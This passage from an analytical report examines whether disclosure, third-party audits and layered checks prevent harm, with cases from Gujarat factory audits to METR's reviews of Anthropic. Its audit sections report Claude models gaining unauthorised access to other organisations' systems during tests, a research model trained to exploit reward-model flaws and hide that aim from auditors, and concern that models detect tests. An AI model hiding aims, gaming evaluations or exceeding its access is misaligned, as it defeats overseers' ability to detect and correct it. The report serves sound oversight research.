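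Drinking water is a better comparison. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to produce annual reports on contaminants, but only the larger ones had to mail them to every customer. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement reduced violations of water standards by 30–44%, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

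Households can't usually choose another water supplier, so competition is unlikely to explain the result. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites the water research as evidence that suppliers act pre-emptively. This is encouraging for people such as job applicants, who can't shop around either. However, a water supplier has to face its customers and local politicians, whereas most applicants have never heard of the company that makes the hiring tool.

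Environmental disclosure has a weaker record overall. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, concludes that such policies often fail to change behaviour, and that the most promising ones work through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or market pressure. By that reasoning, a published error rate would give an applicant more influence if they could use it in a discrimination claim than if they could only disapprove of it.

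### Warnings on products

Warnings are a more direct kind of disclosure because they ask the reader to do something. In a 2016 trial, Noel Brewer and colleagues randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to pictorial or text-only warnings on their cigarette packets for four weeks. In the pictorial group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end of the trial, 5.7% of the pictorial group and 3.8% of the text group had stopped smoking for at least a week.

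Smokers already knew that smoking was dangerous, so the pictures probably worked by making the danger vivid each time they reached for a cigarette. The effect was worthwhile for such a cheap measure, but more than nine in ten smokers in each group were still smoking.

People are also more likely to follow a warning when doing so takes less effort. In a 1989 laboratory experiment by Michael Wogalter and colleagues, many more people obeyed an instruction to wear a mask and gloves when the equipment was nearby than when they had to fetch it. A notice to check every career break will probably work better if the software shows the recruiter the relevant part of the application beside it.

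### The case that mandated disclosure fails

The most sweeping critics are two American law professors. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three states and reviewed research on whether such laws work. They concluded that disclosure regularly fails to inform people or improve their decisions, for reasons that better drafting can't remove:

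- Lawmakers like disclosure because it seems cheap and harmless, so they keep adding more of it.
- Companies have to work out what the law requires, and may have reasons to resist it.
- The people who receive the information often don't want to make the decision, can't understand the details, or have too many other notices to read.

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". It describes 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage closing. Each new document takes attention away from the others. Disclosure can also do harm by displacing better regulation. A legislature that has made employers tell applicants about a hiring tool may feel less need to require that the tool be accurate. Green makes a similar complaint about human oversight.

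Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepts much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism as it applies to disclosures meant to help people make careful decisions. But a disclosure can also be a simple cue that influences a quick decision, as a restaurant grade does. Bubb thinks a general presumption against disclosure would be as dogmatic as a general faith in it, and wants evidence on each kind separately. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* also argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach, since disclosure seems to work in many situations they ignore.

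The critics argue that simplifying a disclosure doesn't make a complicated choice simple. For example, a borrower who knows a mortgage's annual percentage rate still has to decide how to weigh lower monthly payments against more interest over the life of the loan.

An incomplete summary can still be useful. Suppose a standard grade on the page where employers buy hiring tools raises the share of customers who notice the information from 60% to 90%, and the share of those who then understand it from 50% to 80%. If a fifth of the customers who understand it have a better alternative in both cases, 29 out of 200 customers leave instead of 12. The grade would be meaningful only if every provider tested its tool on the same set of applications, which no single provider can arrange.

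The critique is most convincing for notices addressed to applicants, who have little time and even less choice. It is weaker for reports that investors, corporate buyers or regulators read, and it largely doesn't apply to companies that improve their products before they have to publish. Weil, Graham and Fung, who support disclosure, still advise governments to consider other approaches when experts can't agree on a measure or nobody can communicate the risk clearly. Both problems apply much more to the catastrophic risks of frontier AI than to a hiring tool's error rate.

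### What AI developers publish

The best-known measure of openness among AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, against 100 indicators covering matters such as training data, risk tests and use. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published the third edition:

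| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports for seven, researchers' search for six |

Both the rise and the fall in scores partly reflect how the Index was compiled. In 2024 companies could earn points by publishing information in the reports they prepared for the Index. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies, including low-scoring ones such as xAI. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but the researchers had to collect its information themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

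Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues list score changes between those years for six companies, and all six scored lower in 2025, including Meta (by 29 points) and OpenAI (by 14).

The scores fit the action cycle. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, which may have specialist staff to ask questions and other suppliers to choose from. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. The Index itself seems to have encouraged disclosure in 2024, when companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

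Wan and colleagues' findings also support Brundage and colleagues' complaint that developers report too little detail about their tests. No company in the 2025 Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions may score well without being safer or more capable.

Smaller developers' documents have similar gaps. A model card is a short description of a model's purpose, training, performance and limits. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Developers therefore tend to leave out the information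 most relevant to risk.

Liang's team also added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and downloads of those models then rose moderately. Users may prefer well-documented models, but a download doesn't show that anyone read the warnings or used the model more safely.

The new legal duties should make it harder for companies to leave some of these gaps. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher in the 2025 Index, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. But companies chose whether to sign, and the scores predate the start of California's SB 53 in January 2026 and of the EU's enforcement powers that August. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were still voluntary. Some of these companies may have been preparing for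 the laws, as manufacturers did before the pollution register.

The laws' success is better judged by whether a developer that reaches its own danger threshold then delays a release or adds the safeguards it promised than by how many frameworks are published.

### Labels and notices

Labels on AI-generated content influence people, though not always helpfully. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. By Fung and colleagues' standard, such a label has an effect but isn't effective, because it doesn't help people separate truth from falsehood.

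Labels did less to protect people against persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

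Professional users may ignore notices too. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, professionals picked up the AI's bias despite a warning that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

None of these studies links AI disclosure to a reduction in harm. The Index counts what companies publish, the model-card study measured downloads, and the label experiments measured opinions. The strongest evidence that disclosure makes anything safer still comes from research on drinking water. In that case, customers received regular reports on a standard set of contaminants, and regulators had already defined what counted as a violation.

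### Learning from incidents

Incident reporting is meant to help developers avoid one another's mistakes, and it doesn't depend on consumers. It is modelled on aviation, where specialist investigators establish why an aircraft crashed and publish their findings. Someone reports an AI incident, an investigator finds the cause, and other companies learn of it and change their systems.

AI incident databases mostly cover the first link. Volunteers and researchers compile them from news articles, which seldom contain enough technical detail to explain what went wrong. The Uber crash in Tempe was an exception because transport investigators published detailed reports, which the researcher Carl Macrae used to identify 24 sources of risk that other developers might check for.

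How often AI incidents lead to a visible response depends heavily on what counts as a response. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors had tagged a response to only 48 (5%). Most of the tagged reports were reactions from victims or legislators, or comments that journalists had obtained from the company. Only about 3% were official, proactive responses from the developer or the organisation using the system. These expressed an intention to learn, but didn't explain what the company had learned or would change.

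Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, found some response in 71% of 9,705 entries from three databases. They counted responses broadly, including lawsuits, fines, investigations, apologies, promises and denials by anyone involved. A language model extracted the responses from one article per entry, and a check of 375 extracted statements found that 87% were faithful to the article.

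| Study | Entries | What counts as a response | Share with a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | 962 incidents | A report that editors tagged as a response | 5% |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 9,705 entries, with some duplicates | Any reported action, promise or denial | 71% |

Neither figure is the share of faults that somebody fixed. Companies make many repairs privately, which would make both figures too low. But a news article may report a promise that nobody keeps, and Popchanovska and colleagues didn't check whether anyone carried out the reported actions or whether they worked.

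Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that harmed organisations receive more substantial responses than harmed individuals. Microsoft, for example, opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation, but responded with a blog post when its chatbot Tay published racist messages. If the pattern holds, rejected applicants would tend to receive less substantial responses, and their cases are also unlikely to be reported in a newspaper.

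Mandatory reporting could supply the detail that news articles lack. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, which will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Anonymity may make companies more candid, but a summary will help other developers only if it explains what caused the incident. The law covers only the gravest dangers from frontier models, so a hiring tool that wrongly rejects hundreds of people would not have to be reported.

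## Do audits find faults and get them fixed?

If nobody has to report a hiring tool's wrong rejections, an auditor may be the only outsider who finds them. Applicants benefit only if the auditor looks in the right place and reports the problem honestly, and someone then fixes the tool. The best evidence on whether audits work this way comes from factories in western India.

### Factories that paid their own auditors

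Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays a certified auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The scheme's formal safeguards were strong. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

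Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones:

| Feature | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
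| Payment | The factory pays a price it has negotiated | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to accuracy |

The colleges made these repeat measurements, called back-checks, without warning, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the trial, they also measured a sample of the factories that had kept the usual audit arrangement. The auditors of these factories didn't expect the checks. The researchers could compare what auditors reported with what the factories were emitting.

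Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. Honest measurement errors would have scattered on both sides of the limit, so the auditors were evidently making up numbers.

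Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced false reports by about 80%. These figures imply that auditors hid roughly 65% of violations before the change and about 14% after it.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new rules. The new rules therefore changed how auditors behaved, and didn't just attract more honest ones. Checking auditors' qualifications, as Gujarat already did, wouldn't have achieved this.

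### Why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the factories they could survey. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance.

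The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. Factories less than 50% over the limit faced such measures in under 10% of cases, so an honest report gave these factories little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

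The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. Random assignment might have failed on its own if factories could still bribe their auditors, and back-checks alone might have failed if lenient auditors could still win more customers.

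The results also cover only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. About 30% of the factories submitted no audit each year, and the new arrangement didn't clearly change that. Still, the researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300. According to 3ie, a funder of development evaluations that supported this study, the regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

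### What AI audits have in common with Gujarat's

In most AI audits, as in Gujarat's usual arrangement, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody back-checks the auditor's work by repeating a sample of it. Even Illinois's new law for frontier developers doesn't provide for random assignment of auditors or for back-checks.

Anthropic has begun to give some outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR is a nonprofit that raises donations, which makes it less like an auditor who needs the next contract. But Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access, and those who lose it can't do the work.

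Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, and concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also has a separate commercial partnership with Anthropic to help clients adopt Claude models, which gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy, however careful its evaluators are.

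Back-checks should work better for hiring software than for factories, because a stored job application doesn't change between checks, while a factory's emissions may change in the 10 days between two visits. For example, an auditor might reassess 1,000 applications and report 20 errors. If a second reviewer rechecks 200 of them and finds 10 errors where the auditor had found 4, the two can go through the six disputed cases one by one, and a regulator can pay the auditor accordingly.

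Gujarat's legal limits are harder to copy. Its auditors compared a measurement with a number set by the state, whereas an auditor of a frontier model often has to judge whether the developer's safety argument is convincing. Honest auditors may disagree about that, so paying them for agreeing with a back-checker could reward conformity.

### Face analysis and the power of being named

An audit can also lead to repairs without a regulator. In *Gender Shades* (February 2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from three companies that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and they named the companies. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from six countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

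In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit hadn't named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | Named in the original audit? | Original test, 2017 | Repeat test, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
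| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies improved quickly, although the auditors had no legal powers and only an ordinary customer's access. The result is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, though it is often cited as proof that public audits work. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse start. The researchers didn't randomly choose which companies to name, and five companies are too few to rule out other differences between them.

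The named companies also knew how the auditors had tested them, so they may have improved most on that kind of photograph and less on blurred security camera pictures. But ordinary progress is unlikely to explain all of the reductions, which were large and came within about a year of the companies seeing the results. The audit also gave each company an exact fault to fix.

A more accurate product can still do harm, because police can misuse face recognition that works equally well for everyone. In June 2020, during protests against police violence, IBM left the general face recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of its product. The protests probably influenced those decisions more than any error rate did, though the audits had given critics evidence to cite.

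### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest real example of a mandatory audit for the hiring tool. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or employees for promotion must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it;
- publish a summary of the results;
- tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days beforehand.

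The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to change a tool with a bad result.

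The ratio also measures the wrong thing to detect many of the 500 mistaken decisions. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so the audit could miss that a tool wrongly rejects older applicants. It compares the share of each group the tool selects without checking whether they are the right people, so a tool that chose applicants at random would have nearly perfect ratios.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply, and outsiders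 can't check whether that is true.

Publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue the employer. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the city noticed, the fines for a year without an audit could in theory exceed $500,000.

The city seldom enforced the law, according to a December 2025 review by New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department responsible for the law had received two complaints about these tools in two years, and 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17. The department broadly agreed to improve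 its enforcement. Better enforcement could produce more audits, but the law still wouldn't set a pass mark or require anyone to repair a tool.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Union has a stricter scheme. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors have a right to access the platform's data and premises. They check whether it meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. Unless the audit opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

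Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Many had a negative overall opinion even though the auditors found that the platform met most of its obligations. Under the Commission's rules, a single breach makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one faulty form can get the same opinion as a platform that neglects half its obligations. The findings on individual obligations are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

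The audits are still difficult to compare, because the Act doesn't specify how far a platform must reduce a systemic risk. Auditors often tested a platform against the platform's own interpretation of the law. Some also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This avoided prejudging a legal case, but it left their audits without conclusions where doubts about the platform were greatest.

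Platforms responded with lists of planned fixes, which is more than most New York employers have published. It is less clear whether the audits led to penalties. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and obstacles for researchers. The Commission published its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits can't have started that case.

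### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. Part of it covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

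Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a much weaker endorsement than the word "low" suggests, because it may not hold for the next, more capable model.

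METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence that an auditor can correct a false impression left by public disclosure.

Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues described METR's review as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they had little chance of finding something the company had overlooked. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed passages. It did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But a company with a veto can suppress the most critical reviews, so the published ones may be more favourable than the full set.

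Anthropic was already replacing these terms when the review appeared on 20 October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that five days earlier the company had announced employee-like access for six METR evaluators, with no right to veto their conclusions. The first results appeared in November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the risk that AI would take over AI research and accelerate it dangerously. The evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But after seeing extensive private data, they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

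The public can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to that review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered and describe some of what was missing. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found no important redactions beyond those it noted. Deeper access may therefore make an auditor's verdict better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

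### What changed after METR looked

Some of METR's criticism led to revisions. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. In the same period, Anthropic rewrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 after METR reviewed an earlier draft. A better-argued report is useful to anyone deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't make the model safer.

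There is better evidence that outside review brought a security problem to light. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' activity.

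That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff discovered the missing ones in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR hadn't pointed to the fourth incident, but preparing for an outsider made the company look again. The prospect of publishing pollution figures similarly led American manufacturers to promise cuts in advance.

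The episode also shows that auditors who rely on material a company selects risk missing what the company missed. If Anthropic had sent METR only the transcripts from its first search, METR could not have found the fourth incident in them.

### What auditors miss with limited access

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested how much access to a model helps auditors. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that rate AI answers, and to hide this aim when asked about it. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could study its internal parameters and training data, and all of them discovered the aim. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed.

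One team's failure is weak evidence, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The researchers had also planted the fault, and a fault in a real model may not leave such clear traces in its training data. But the result is to be expected given the limits of black-box testing, since the model had learned to hide what the auditors were asking about.

Official tests of diesel cars failed for a similar reason. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured two of its cars on the road and found nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the American limit. The road tests exposed the deception because the software couldn't detect them, though access to the software might have exposed it too. Language models may also detect tests, without any engineer intending it. In its review of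 the sabotage report, METR (2026) warned that this might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Auditors also miss faults outside the area they agreed to examine. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, those filters weren't running on conversations with the company's contractors. The gap affected 133 million conversations. An evaluator who tested only the public product could have found the filters working. Finding the gap required asking for a list of every route to the model and checking each one.

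For the hiring tool, a random sample of applications is usually enough, but the auditor must draw it. If the provider chooses the 1,000 applications, it can leave out people with career breaks, and the auditor may honestly report an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%.

### From a finding to a repair

The audits differ in who controls the auditor, what the auditor can see, which standard applies and what follows a bad result:

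| Audit | Who chooses and pays | Access | Standard | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual rules | The factory | Visits by appointment | Legal limits | Severe penalties, but few honest reports |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers assign; a central fund pays | The same | The same | Severe penalties, mainly for the worst factories |
| Face analysis | Researchers act on their own initiative | An ordinary customer's | Error rates for each group | Bad publicity |
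| New York hiring tools | The employer or the tool's maker | Whatever data the company supplies | A ratio with no pass mark | No duty to repair |
| EU platforms | The platform | A legal right to data and premises | Often the platform's reading of the law | A plan within a month, and possibly a fine |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic admits a nonprofit | One internal report, later much more | Mostly the company's own thresholds | No fixed duty |

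The clearest comparison comes from Gujarat, where the auditors' incentives changed while the limits, penalties and factories' access rules stayed the same, and honest reporting rose sharply. Changing who hires and pays auditors is therefore the reform with the best evidence, as long as someone also checks their work.

Access matters most when a company or a model may be hiding something. The face analysis audit needed almost no access, because anyone could submit a photograph and compare the answer with the truth. Its precise standard also helped, because Microsoft knew which group its product failed and by how much. A platform that receives a negative opinion on "systemic risk" may reasonably be unsure what would count as success.

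The effect of an audit can be treated as another chain of fractions. Suppose one flaw causes 300 of the hiring tool's 500 errors. Let *s* be the chance that the auditor spots the flaw, *h* the chance that an auditor who spots it reports it, and *r* the chance that the provider then repairs it. On average, the audit prevents

300 × *s* × *h* × *r*

errors. The Gujarat figures give a rough idea of *h*: about 35% of violations appeared in the reports under the usual rules and 86% under the new ones. Whether AI auditors would respond as strongly is unknown, and the values of *s* and *r* below are only illustrative:

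| Arrangement | *s* | *h* | *r* | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider chooses and pays the auditor | 90% | 35% | 50% | 47 |
| A regulator assigns the auditor and checks the work | 90% | 86% | 50% | 116 |
| The regulator also enforces repairs | 90% | 86% | 90% | 209 |
| A regulator assigns the auditor, but nobody requires repairs | 90% | 86% | 10% | 23 |

With these numbers, an independent auditor prevents fewer errors if nobody has to act on its findings than a compromised auditor does if half of its occasional honest reports lead to repairs. Even if New York assigned auditors at random, applicants could still face the same faulty tool. To prevent this, the city would have to set a standard the tool can fail, and make the employer stop using a failed tool until a second test shows that the provider has fixed it.

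## Do the layers fail together, and do they help or weaken one another?

A second test of a repaired hiring tool protects applicants only if it can catch what the first test missed. The same is true of any added layer. The product rule gave 4 remaining errors out of 500 for three layers that each miss 20%, but that rule applies only when the layers' misses are unrelated.

### The arithmetic with a shared blind spot

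Suppose 10% of the tool's errors are of a kind that all three layers miss. For example, the tool may misread degrees from a country whose universities none of the reviewers know. Each layer still misses 20% of errors overall, so testing the layers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

The shared kind accounts for 10 of those 20 percentage points. Each layer therefore misses 10 of the other 90 errors in every hundred, or 11.1%. If these remaining misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three layers is

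0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 0.101.

That is about 10.1%, or 51 errors out of 500 instead of 4.

| Number of layers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 56 |
| 3 | 4 | 51 |
| 4 | 1 | 50 |

A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would achieve almost nothing. But if one of the three learned how those degrees work, and then missed such errors no more often than other errors, only 6 errors would remain. The employer should therefore find out what its reviewers all overlook before it hires another.

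Researchers usually measure shared failure as a correlation, which is 0 when two checkers' misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the checkers' miss rates and *ρ* the correlation. By the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for two AI models, the share of errors that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

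With two miss rates of 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. The blind spot for foreign degrees corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how many errors get past them all. Suppose errors come in four equally common kinds, and each of three layers misses two of them. In one arrangement, each pair of layers misses a different kind in common, so no errors get past all three. In another, all three layers miss the same kind, so a quarter of errors get through, and each layer also misses one kind that the others catch. The pairwise correlations are the same in both arrangements, because each layer misses half the errors and any two layers have a quarter of the errors in common among their misses. An employer therefore has to test all its layers on the same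 errors to find out how many get through.

### How nuclear engineers discount a second checker

Nuclear engineers have long had to quantify how much a second human checker adds. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator. Yang and Park explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, each with its own equation.

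Let *N* be the second checker's miss rate when working independently. The equations give the chance that this person misses an error that the first checker has already missed. The last two columns assume that both checkers miss 20% of the hiring tool's 500 errors:

| Dependence | Equation | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 20% | 20 |
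| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 24% | 24 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 31% | 31 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 60% | 60 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

An analyst chooses the level based on factors such as how closely the two people work in time and place. Suppose a recruiter hands each rejection to a colleague at the next desk, who sees the decision and initials the form. An analyst might call that high dependence, in which case 60 errors get through. If the colleague sits in another office and reads only the application, dependence may be low, and 24 get through.

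Under high dependence, a better second checker hardly helps. If the second checker's miss rate falls from 20% to 2%, the chance that they miss an error the first checker also missed falls only from 60% to 51%. Separating the two checkers would reduce that chance much more, and it might cost less than training the second one.

The equations look more precise than they are. Swain and Guttmann set the levels of dependence largely by judgement, which is why Yang and Park have tried to update them with experimental data. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the levels don't cover the range of possible dependence consistently. An employer could reasonably use the equations as a warning against treating a second signature as a fully independent check, but not as a measure of dependence among its own staff.

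### Independent programmers with the same mistakes

The classic test of independence comes from software. Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote on each answer, on the assumption that separate teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and agreed not to discuss it with the others.

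The programs that passed an initial test were very reliable. Over one million further tests, six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works on paper but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the students' mathematics and thought the written specification was sound. Each shared fault they examined involved students from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain it.

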